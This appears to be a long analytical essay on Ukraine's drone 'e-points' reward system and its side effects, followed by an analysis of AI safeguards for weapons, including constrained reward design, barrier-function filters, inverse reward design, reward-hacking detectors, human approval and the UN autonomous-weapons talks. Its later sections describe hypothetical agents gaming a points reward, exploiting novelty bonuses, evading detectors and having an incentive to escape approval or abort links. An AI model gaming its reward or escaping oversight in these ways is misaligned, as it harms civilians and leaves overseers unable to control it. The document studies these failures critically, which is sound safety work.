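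A unit spends its points at Brave1 Market, an online store, and the Defence Ministry pays the manufacturer. According to *What do front-line units pick most ...* (Mukhina, 2026), units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment by November 2026. In June 2025 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points, one with a thermal camera 4.5, and a Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, 43. His former brigade had earned more than 25,000 points the month before and traded them for 600 Vampires.

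### What each target earns

The most recent detailed values come from Barker's October 2025 report. *Ukraine's 'Army of Drones' Bonus Drives 31% Monthly Increase In Kills* (Cleave, January 2026) gives several of the same figures.

| Target | Points |
|---|---|
| Infantryman | 8 if wounded, 12 if killed |
| Drone pilot | 15 if wounded, 25 if killed |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |
| Tank | 20 if damaged, 40 if destroyed |
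| Multiple rocket launcher | 50 (Cleave) or up to 70 (Barker) |

Accounts of the point values differ. In August 2025 a battalion commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a tank was worth only eight points. By May 2026 the values were classified, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Later announcements have given only ratios. On 4 December 2026 the ministry said that short-range air defence units would earn five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone as for a propeller-driven one (Laichter, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, 2026).

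Ukraine awards extra points for prisoners because it needs Russians to exchange for its own captured soldiers. A capture earns ten times as many points as a kill, so the scoring favours trying to capture a soldier rather than kill him, even if the attempt succeeds only slightly more than one time in ten. Officials defend the programme with casualty figures, which do not show whether the extra points have produced more prisoners.

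### What followed when the values changed

Crews initially earned two points for killing an infantryman, or three by Shevko's account, and they concentrated on vehicles. Shevko reports that some chased armoured carriers while Russian infantry came dangerously close. After heated meetings between the commander-in-chief and drone commanders, the reward for killing an infantryman rose to six points, and later to 12.

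Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister who helped devise the programme as digital minister, said in an interview that the change from two to six points had doubled the number of Russians killed in a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Politico*. Officials then counted 18,000 Russians killed or wounded in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) attributes this partly to the increase from six to 12 points.

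These totals are weak evidence of how point values affect what crews do. Kyiv raised the value of infantry because Russia was sending forward more small groups on foot, and crews who meet more infantry will kill more of them however many points they earn. Barker says the value rose to 12 points in May 2025, while Laichter says September, so it is unclear which months to compare. The count also comes from the videos that earn points, so a higher value gives crews more reason to film and submit kills they might otherwise have left out.

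Losses can also rise without a change in points values. Cleave reports a 31 per cent increase between November and December 2025, although an infantryman was worth 12 points in both October and January. The Washington Post notes that Russian losses tend to peak in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in. A better test would compare infantry's share of all strikes just before and just after a change in points, preferably one made in only some sectors.

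In April 2026 the ministry announced that killing a drone operator would earn twice as many points as killing an infantryman. The published values already had about the same ratio, 25 points to 12, so either the points for infantry had since risen or the ministry was restating the existing ratio. The ministry also removed a limit on how far from the front units could earn points for locating drone crews, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*.

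Some testimony indicates that such changes redirect effort. In Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says units now have a reason to pursue barracks, and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the points have changed what soldiers attack. But Ukraine was also acquiring new drones that could reach those targets.

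The strategy behind the infantry score resembles Westmoreland's. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of about 50,000 Russian losses a month, enough to exceed reinforcements, and in May Fedorov said that for five months running Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst, told The Washington Post that the estimate was reasonable but that Russian forces were not shrinking significantly. Video makes the count far more credible than the body counts radioed in by troops in Vietnam, but it cannot show whether attrition will end the war.

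### False claims, neglected work and soldiers' complaints

The best-documented side effect is false reporting. In December 2024 one brigade claimed more destroyed targets than Ukraine's most famous drone units, and its neighbours were suspicious. The journalist Yurii Butusov investigated and reported in *Destruction rating* that the brigade had counted some deaths several times. It had also claimed to have killed two four-man assault groups, though its video did not show their deaths, and to have destroyed an armoured vehicle that was undamaged.

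The verifiers deducted 300 points, the award for killing 50 infantrymen at the rate Barker gives for that period. Butusov still considered the brigade highly effective. He blamed the brigade's own checks and a reorganisation in Kyiv that had left it unclear who ran the verification team. Neighbouring units can now examine one another's reports, but he says that seeing each other's results makes them compete for targets.

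Brovdi said that in some units analysts rejected 40 of every 100 targets submitted in April 2026, according to dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted*. He has set up a separate audit body that checks claims at command posts before they go to Kyiv. Some of the rejected claims may have been real strikes with poor footage. Brovdi also estimates that about 20 per cent of hits go unrecorded because nobody can confirm them, for example when a drone brings down a building with soldiers inside.

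Soldiers have described other side effects to reporters, but there is no count of how often they happen. Dmytro, a soldier, complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and attacked vehicles that were already disabled. These attacks can still be useful, because the Russians might otherwise tow the vehicles away and repair them. A drone commander in the Achilles regiment told Barker that crews had argued in online chats over who hit a vehicle first. Shevko adds that some units have withheld intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones. Shevko also says that crews flying drones 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines earn nothing if they cannot film the result.

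Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles regiment, blames this behaviour on selfish commanders and says they are a minority. He described a hit on a vehicle for which his regiment and a National Guard brigade each insisted the other take the credit.

Gusiev, in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*, summarises a larger dispute in early 2026 over whether the points had distorted the whole campaign. Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in Ukraine's army, said the points had focused attention on infantry at the front line while Russian crews destroyed Ukrainian vehicles and communications far behind it. Brovdi replied that ground commanders kept asking for strikes on infantry and that he had too few crews. Infantry made up 39 per cent of his forces' targets, against a planned 30 per cent. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer, largely agreed with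 O'Leary but added that Russian jamming now stopped most Ukrainian attack drones from reaching the rear.

The overshoot of nine percentage points could equally be explained by points drawing crews towards infantry or by commanders asking crews to target infantry. Nobody in the dispute offered a way to tell these explanations apart.

### The case for paying by results

The government's strongest argument for the points system is that it produces evidence. Every strike that earns points leaves a recording, and drones hit nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, according to the President of Ukraine (2026). Fedorov says the recordings show which weapons work and where. In the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue that the recordings could also help investigators establish whether a strike was lawful. They concede that units may be free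 not to submit recordings of questionable strikes, and that the reward might tempt crews to fire on incomplete intelligence.

A recording may also leave it unclear whether a strike was lawful. In a video that a Ukrainian brigade submitted in April 2026, a soldier throws his hands above his head as the drone reaches him, then starts to run before the video cuts out. The Washington Post describes his reaction as panic.

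Supporters argue that equipment should go to the units that use it well, and that those units know best what they need. Zhluktenko values being able to buy the particular drone his operators are used to, instead of whatever the ministry sends. Critics answer that a unit needs drones to earn the points that buy more. Fedorov himself called the process "a self-reinforcing cycle", and units in a quiet sector may earn few points this month but face a Russian attack the next. According to Shevko, though, many units got only about a fifth of their drones through the programme in mid-2025, so the points supplemented other supplies. Some units waited months for deliveries at that time. Mukhina puts the wait for items in stock at about eight days by November 2026, although Irta-Fax's *Виплати за єБали затримуються* (2026) reports that the ministry had acknowledged late payments to manufacturers that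 September.

The ministry can change a point value that causes problems. It did so when crews neglected infantry, and it has since added points for reconnaissance, evacuation and resupply by ground robot. The American body count in the Vietnam War had no such mechanism. But because each point value applies along the whole front, it cannot reflect what a particular commander needs at a given time.

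### The raft that earned nothing

A drone pilot with the call sign Red told Barker that his team was waiting to attack an armoured vehicle towing a log raft, used for crossing rivers, when another team hit the vehicle first. Red's team burned the raft instead. He said this accomplished the mission but earned no points, because none are awarded for rafts.

Suppose a crew in a similar position has one basic drone ready before dark. Ten Russian soldiers plan to cross a river on a raft that night, and the local commander wants to stop them. An abandoned tank with a broken track stands in a field nearby. Assume the drone destroys whatever it hits and the analysts award full points.

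| Target | Points earned | After paying for the drone | What it does for the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled tank | 40 | 38.7 | Nothing that night |
| Two infantrymen on a motorcycle | 24 | 22.7 | Two fewer enemies, but the crossing goes ahead |
| Raft | 0 | −1.3 | Stops the crossing |

Destroying the tank would earn the crew 30 new drones, while burning the raft would leave it one drone short. Burning the raft also removes future targets. If the ten soldiers cross and the crew kills five of them, using two drones for each, it earns 5 × 12 − 10 × 1.3 = 47 points, but the other five are then on the Ukrainian side of the river. As with the regenerating shields in StarCraft, the crew scores more by leaving the threat in place than by ending it early.

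If the ministry awarded more than 40 points for a raft, the raft would be the best target here, but crews would also go after rafts on stretches of river that nobody intends to cross. A simpler remedy for human crews is to follow orders. Red's team burned the raft even though it earned no points. Fedorenko told The Guardian that his crews are sometimes ordered to destroy low-scoring targets and that the task comes before the points.

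### If a machine pursued the points

The points already influence which autonomous functions Ukraine uses. Units can earn them for destroying targets with AI guidance, and Fedorov told The Guardian that the programme encourages drones that use AI to recommend targets and to steer in the last moments of flight. However, the points go to the unit, and in his account they are an incentive for people, not a reward function inside the drone.

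Rewarding crews for using such drones does not show whether developers train the software on the strike videos. The archive would be valuable training data because analysts have already checked what each accepted video shows, but it would be a skewed sample. Crews earn nothing for holding fire, so they have no reason to submit footage of an ambulance they recognised and left alone. Hits that are hard to film are also missing. A detector trained only on accepted strikes would have many examples of tanks and few of the things it must not confuse with them.

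An agent trained to maximise the points would behave differently from Red. It would destroy the tank, and with enough practice in a simulator that included river crossings, it could learn to leave rafts alone because they deliver infantry. Since only verified hits score, it would also learn to prefer soldiers in the open to soldiers in a building, whatever the commander needed. The published values deduct no points for hitting a civilian. A Ukrainian pilot who did so could face prosecution, but the agent would lose only the drone, as it would after a miss.

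Correcting the agent would also take longer. Crews can respond to new point values as soon as the ministry announces them, but an agent trained on the old values would keep pursuing them until somebody retrained it, unless its designers had made the current values an input. The ministry also learns about badly set values because soldiers complain about them in meetings and to journalists. An agent would not complain, and it would score very well even if it ignored rafts.

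In March 2026 the ministry introduced a multiplier that gives extra points for new ways of using drones, to help good tactics spread. With human crews, reviewers can ask the inventors of an unfamiliar tactic what they were trying to do. The same bonus in a reward function would encourage an agent to search for unfamiliar ways to score, including ones that exploit the rules, and a single update could spread a successful exploit to every drone running the same software.

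## Constraints, limits and approval as safeguards on an objective

A designer who turned Ukraine's point values into a reward function could add a deduction for hitting civilians, but the points from enough kills would outweigh it. A constraint instead rules out policies that do too much harm, however well they score.

Let J_R(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) the expected harm it does over a mission. The two designs are

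Penalty: maximise J_R(π) − λ · J_C(π)
Constraint: maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where λ is the number of points deducted per unit of harm and d is the most harm the designer will accept on average.

Suppose each target destroyed earns 10 points. A careful policy destroys 10 targets per mission and kills 0.1 civilians on average, while a reckless one destroys 60 and kills four.

| | Careful | Reckless |
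|---|---|---|
| Score with no deduction | 100 | 600 |
| Score with 30 points deducted per death | 97 | 480 |
| Score with 100 points deducted per death | 90 | 200 |
| Score with 150 points deducted per death | 85 | 0 |
| Allowed under a limit of 0.5 deaths | Yes | No |

Deducting 150 points per death is enough to make the careful policy win. But in a district where the reckless policy can destroy 120 targets for the same four deaths, it scores 1,200 − 600 = 600 and wins again. The designer would have to set a new penalty for every district, whereas the limit of 0.5 excludes the reckless policy in both districts.

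An agent that maximises reward will cause as much harm as the limit allows. If it flies recklessly on one mission in ten and carefully on the rest, it kills 0.49 civilians per mission on average, which is within the limit, and raises its average score from 100 to 150.

A limit on the average also permits single disasters. A policy that harms nobody on 99 missions and kills 50 people on the hundredth averages 0.5 deaths per mission. The designer could instead limit the average harm in the worst 1 per cent of missions, which for this policy is 50 deaths. That is a much better test, but 10,000 simulated missions would provide only 100 cases for estimating that average. Neither limit reproduces the law, which requires a judgement about each attack and sets no permitted total of civilian deaths.

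### A cap on every run

A stricter design stops the agent as soon as it has done a set amount of harm. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) works out what such a cap could guarantee. In the simulation, a robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor gives the same reading either way. An agent trained on the sensor's readings hid two patches of dirt and carried none to the bin.

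Osei then deducted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt or ended a run still carrying some. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Osei concludes that the deduction eliminated the gaming, but according to the published totals, the robot ended its run still carrying a third patch, which the deduction was also meant to prevent.

In this grid, the sensor's score always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of exploits. If the program ended a run after K exploits, deliveries could never fall more than K below the score on any run, not just on average. Osei derived this guarantee but trained the robot only with the fixed deduction, a penalty that doesn't provide it. Both the cutoff and the deduction require the designer to know the exploits in advance.

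A cap on a weapon has to count something the weapon can detect, so a drone's cap can be based on the number of munitions it has released but not on the number of people it has wrongly killed.

### Control barrier functions

Some limits concern quantities that an aircraft can measure and predict, such as its height. Engineers can enforce these with a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter between the agent and the controls changes any command that would make h negative. In the standard form, the filter requires

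rate of change of h ≥ −α · h.

Let h be the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude and α be 0.1 per second, so that the filter limits the descent rate to αh. At 2,000 feet above the minimum, the aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At 100 feet the limit is 10 feet per second, and at the minimum the aircraft may not descend at all. The filter does not use the agent's reward, so it applies the same limit whether the agent is diving to escape an opponent or because its training went wrong.

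Guardrails, the filter tested on the X-62A, uses a variant of this idea. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. If m is the smallest safety margin along the predicted path, the filter sends the aircraft

(1 − w) · pilot's command + w · backup command, with w = e^(−βm).

With an illustrative β of 0.002 per foot, the backup command has a weight of 14 per cent when the margin is 1,000 feet, 82 per cent at 100 feet and 100 per cent at zero. The X-62A's older safety trips disconnected the experimental controller, while this filter usually leaves the pilot or agent with part of the control.

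*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, which covered 14 test points. A human pilot, not an AI agent, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. The limits were an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, a geofence, and a load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the geofence, the minimum altitude and the load limits.

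The team reports success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and behind the geofence, but the load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter capped the load the pilot could command, but the real controls slightly overshot that command. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft, a point mass flying without wind, so these small failures help show how far the real aircraft departs from it. Fourteen test points flown by a person also don't show what a learned agent might find if it trained for millions of runs against the same filter.

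### Why the method works for altitude but not for civilian status

To enforce a minimum altitude, the filter needs a reading of the current altitude, a model of how commands will change it, and a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft safe. A designer who wanted to keep a weapon away from civilians would have trouble getting the equivalent reading and model.

No instrument measures civilian status, so the designer would have to use a classifier's output, for example by requiring at least 95 per cent confidence that a person is a combatant. A filter could guarantee that the weapon never fires when confidence is below that threshold, but the classifier could still be wrong about the person. The guarantee would apply to the target profile, which is itself a proxy for whether the person is a combatant.

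Altitude also changes gradually and mostly in response to the aircraft's own commands. A soldier can surrender in a second, and nothing in the drone's flight path predicts it, so the filter has no steadily shrinking margin to act on. The backup manoeuvre is the easiest part before the weapon releases a munition, because it can hold fire. After release, it may have no safe alternative.

Barrier functions can still protect people whose location is known. A filter could keep a munition's predicted point of impact at least 500 metres from every hospital on a list. Its main weakness is then that the list may be wrong. The school at Minab would have had no protection if the database still described it as part of a naval base.

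### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another safeguard allows for the possibility that the designer forgot something. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017, a year after their paper on the off switch. The agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted. If w̃ is the written reward and w a possible true one, Bayes's rule gives

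P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) · P(w).

The term P(w̃ | w) is high if an agent that followed the written reward w̃ in the training environment would also have scored well under the true reward w. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava, which the training maps did not include. The written reward worked well on those maps whether lava is harmless or disastrous, so the robot cannot infer from it which is true. A cautious agent plans for the worse possibility and avoids the lava.

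Suppose a designer gives a drone 10 points for each launcher it hits and trains it in a simulator without ambulances. Its software allows for three possible values for hitting an ambulance: +10, 0 and −40. The drone then finds an object that is a launcher with probability 0.7 and an ambulance with probability 0.3. A strike is worth 10, 7 or −5 points on average, depending on which value is correct, so a drone that plans for the worst case holds fire.

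If the lowest value on the drone's list had been −20, the worst case would have been 7 − 6 = 1 point, and the drone would have fired. Someone therefore still has to consider that hitting an ambulance could be as bad as −40, although nobody has to be certain.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that the written reward produced good behaviour in training. If the simulator contained ambulances and the designer forgot to score them, the agent would treat the omission as evidence that ambulances don't matter. An enemy could also exploit the agent's caution by making launchers look unlike anything in the training data.

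### Detecting gaming before deployment

Developers can also look for gaming in an agent's test runs. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six automatic detectors and applies them to 15,247 training runs in 15 simulated environments. One detector flags runs whose proxy reward is unusually high compared with the true result. Others check for sudden jumps in reward, strange sequences of actions or impossible scores.

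Three experts labelled 2,156 of the runs and judged that 21.3 per cent involved gaming. The detectors found 81.7 per cent of those cases, and 78.4 per cent of the runs they flagged involved gaming. In 1,000 such runs, the detectors would flag about 222, including 48 that did not involve gaming, and would miss 39 that did.

These results would look worse for an agent that rarely games its score. If only 10 of 1,000 runs involved gaming and the detectors had the same error rates, they would find about eight cases and raise about 60 false alarms. People would have to watch about 68 recordings to find those eight, which is still far less work than watching 1,000 and is practical before deployment.

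Several of the detectors also need a measure of the true objective, which is a harder requirement to meet. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method where people disagree about the objective. In a battle simulator, the programmers know which simulated people are civilians even if the agent does not, so testers can compare the agent's score with the number of civilians it killed. They cannot do this for harms the simulator leaves out, such as villagers' anger months after a raid.

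Changes to rewards and training reduced gaming by up to 54.6 per cent in the controlled experiments, but lowered performance by 9.1 per cent. Shihab and colleagues expect worse results in practice, partly because agents may learn to evade the detectors. Evasion would be a particular danger if developers included the detectors' output in the training reward. The number of flagged runs would then be a proxy too, and a low number would be weaker evidence that the agent was behaving well.

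### Limits on area, time and targets

A commander can limit the damage from a bad objective without knowing what is wrong with it. The December 2025 draft text of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) lists limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. It also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that destroys or disables it automatically.

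Limits on time and area reinforce each other. A munition that flies at 150 kilometres per hour can travel 50 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it can reach any point in an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. In ten minutes it can reach a quarter of that area. If one civilian vehicle per 100 square kilometres matches the target profile, the shorter limit reduces the number at risk from about 79 to 20. A geofence could reduce it further, provided the munition can still determine its position when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

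The agent pursues the same objective within these limits. With only two munitions, an agent rewarded per strike will choose the two easiest targets, which may be decoys or abandoned trucks. The cap prevents a third bad strike but doesn't improve the first two. Commanders are also under pressure to relax limits that make a weapon less useful, such as a shorter flight time, which spares civilian vehicles but gives a hidden launcher more chance to survive.

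### Approval and abort

Human approval can catch errors that nobody anticipated, and an abort order lets operators respond to events after launch. Both depend on a working communications link, and a badly designed score can give a learned agent an incentive to escape them. Even if the agent never escapes them, operators can start approving requests out of habit.

Suppose a system proposes 200 strikes in a shift and 190 are sound. An operator who approves everything without looking will be right 95 per cent of the time. Operators who do check will usually find nothing wrong, so they will learn to see checking as unnecessary, and any superior who counts approved strikes will prefer the operator who checks least. The reported 20-second reviews of targets proposed by Lavender suggest the same habit of approving with little checking.

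If an operator approves 95 per cent of 200 proposals, the ten rejections could be all ten bad proposals, or ten sound ones while every bad one was approved. Airport security distinguishes such cases by sometimes inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and recording whether the screener notices. A targeting system could similarly insert recorded scenes of ambulances or surrendering soldiers into its proposals, while preventing the weapon from acting on them. If an operator rejected only four of ten such scenes, commanders would know that the approval step was failing before anyone died as a result.

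Such tests would take time during an attack, and operators might learn to recognise the recordings. The tests also would not help an operator whose real evidence is wrong, like the captain of the *Gettysburg*.

### What American policy requires

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level of control and does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander's decision to launch a weapon into a defined area for a defined time could satisfy the directive.

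Several of the directive's other provisions address bad objectives more directly. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further human input. If software changes or further machine learning alter how the weapon operates, it may have to be tested again.

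Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some categories, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The main weakness of these reviews is that they depend on the tests officials see, which can leave out as much as Patriot's did.

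### The United Nations talks in late 2026

The UN expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report describes lethal autonomous weapons and covers the need for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility for what the weapons do.

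The adopted wording differs from the December 2025 draft. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting the following week, where Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

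*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two timetables that governments considered in October. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

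The conference in November agreed to two more years of drafting, with the legal form left open, and adopted neither negotiating mandate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia could block a treaty mandate. They could do so even though 98 states supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to a campaign group's count reported by JURIST. Switzerland, which presided, called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

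Even if it were binding, the December 2025 draft would not set rules for the reward function used to train a weapon. It would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during operations, and it calls for states to test weapons in realistic simulations. But a developer could comply with the rule on learning and still field a weapon that had learned from a flawed reward function beforehand.

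### Commander's intent

Armies already have a way to give orders without a score. A statement of commander's intent explains the purpose of an operation and the situation that should exist when it ends. For the air-defence mission, it might read: "Destroy the two radars near the river so that our aircraft can cross safely between five and eleven." A subordinate who knows the purpose can save the missiles if the crews abandon the radars before dawn, or attack a third radar if one appears, even though the order mentioned only two.

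Officers use shared training to fill in what an order leaves unsaid, and they can ask when they are unsure. A conventional targeting program cannot use the purpose stated after "so that" in an order, but a language model can use it along with the task.

Evidence is mixed on whether such models would reliably follow the purpose. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, an explicit instruction against an exploit worked much better in some tasks than in others. A model that understands an order can still misread the picture, as models did in Vals AI's drone scenes. Skill at answering questions about an order is also weak evidence of how a model will act on it. Developers train these models partly on rewards, so a model may have learned to produce explanations that graders like.

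Armies use a backbrief to check that subordinates understand an order by having them explain to the commander how they plan to carry it out. A commander could ask the same of a model. Officers could write 200 situations for the radar mission, including a radar that stops transmitting, a crew with raised hands and a truck that might be an ambulance, then compare the model's choices with their own. They should run the situations in a simulator where the model has to act, because a correct written answer would not show that the model would hold fire.

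A more cautious arrangement would use the model only before launch, to translate the commander's order into a list of conditions: permitted targets, an area, a time limit and places to avoid. An officer would check the list and a simpler program would enforce it. The model would then not decide when to fire, and the officer would have something short to read. But the list would again consist of measurable conditions, and the officer could easily miss an item that the model had left out.
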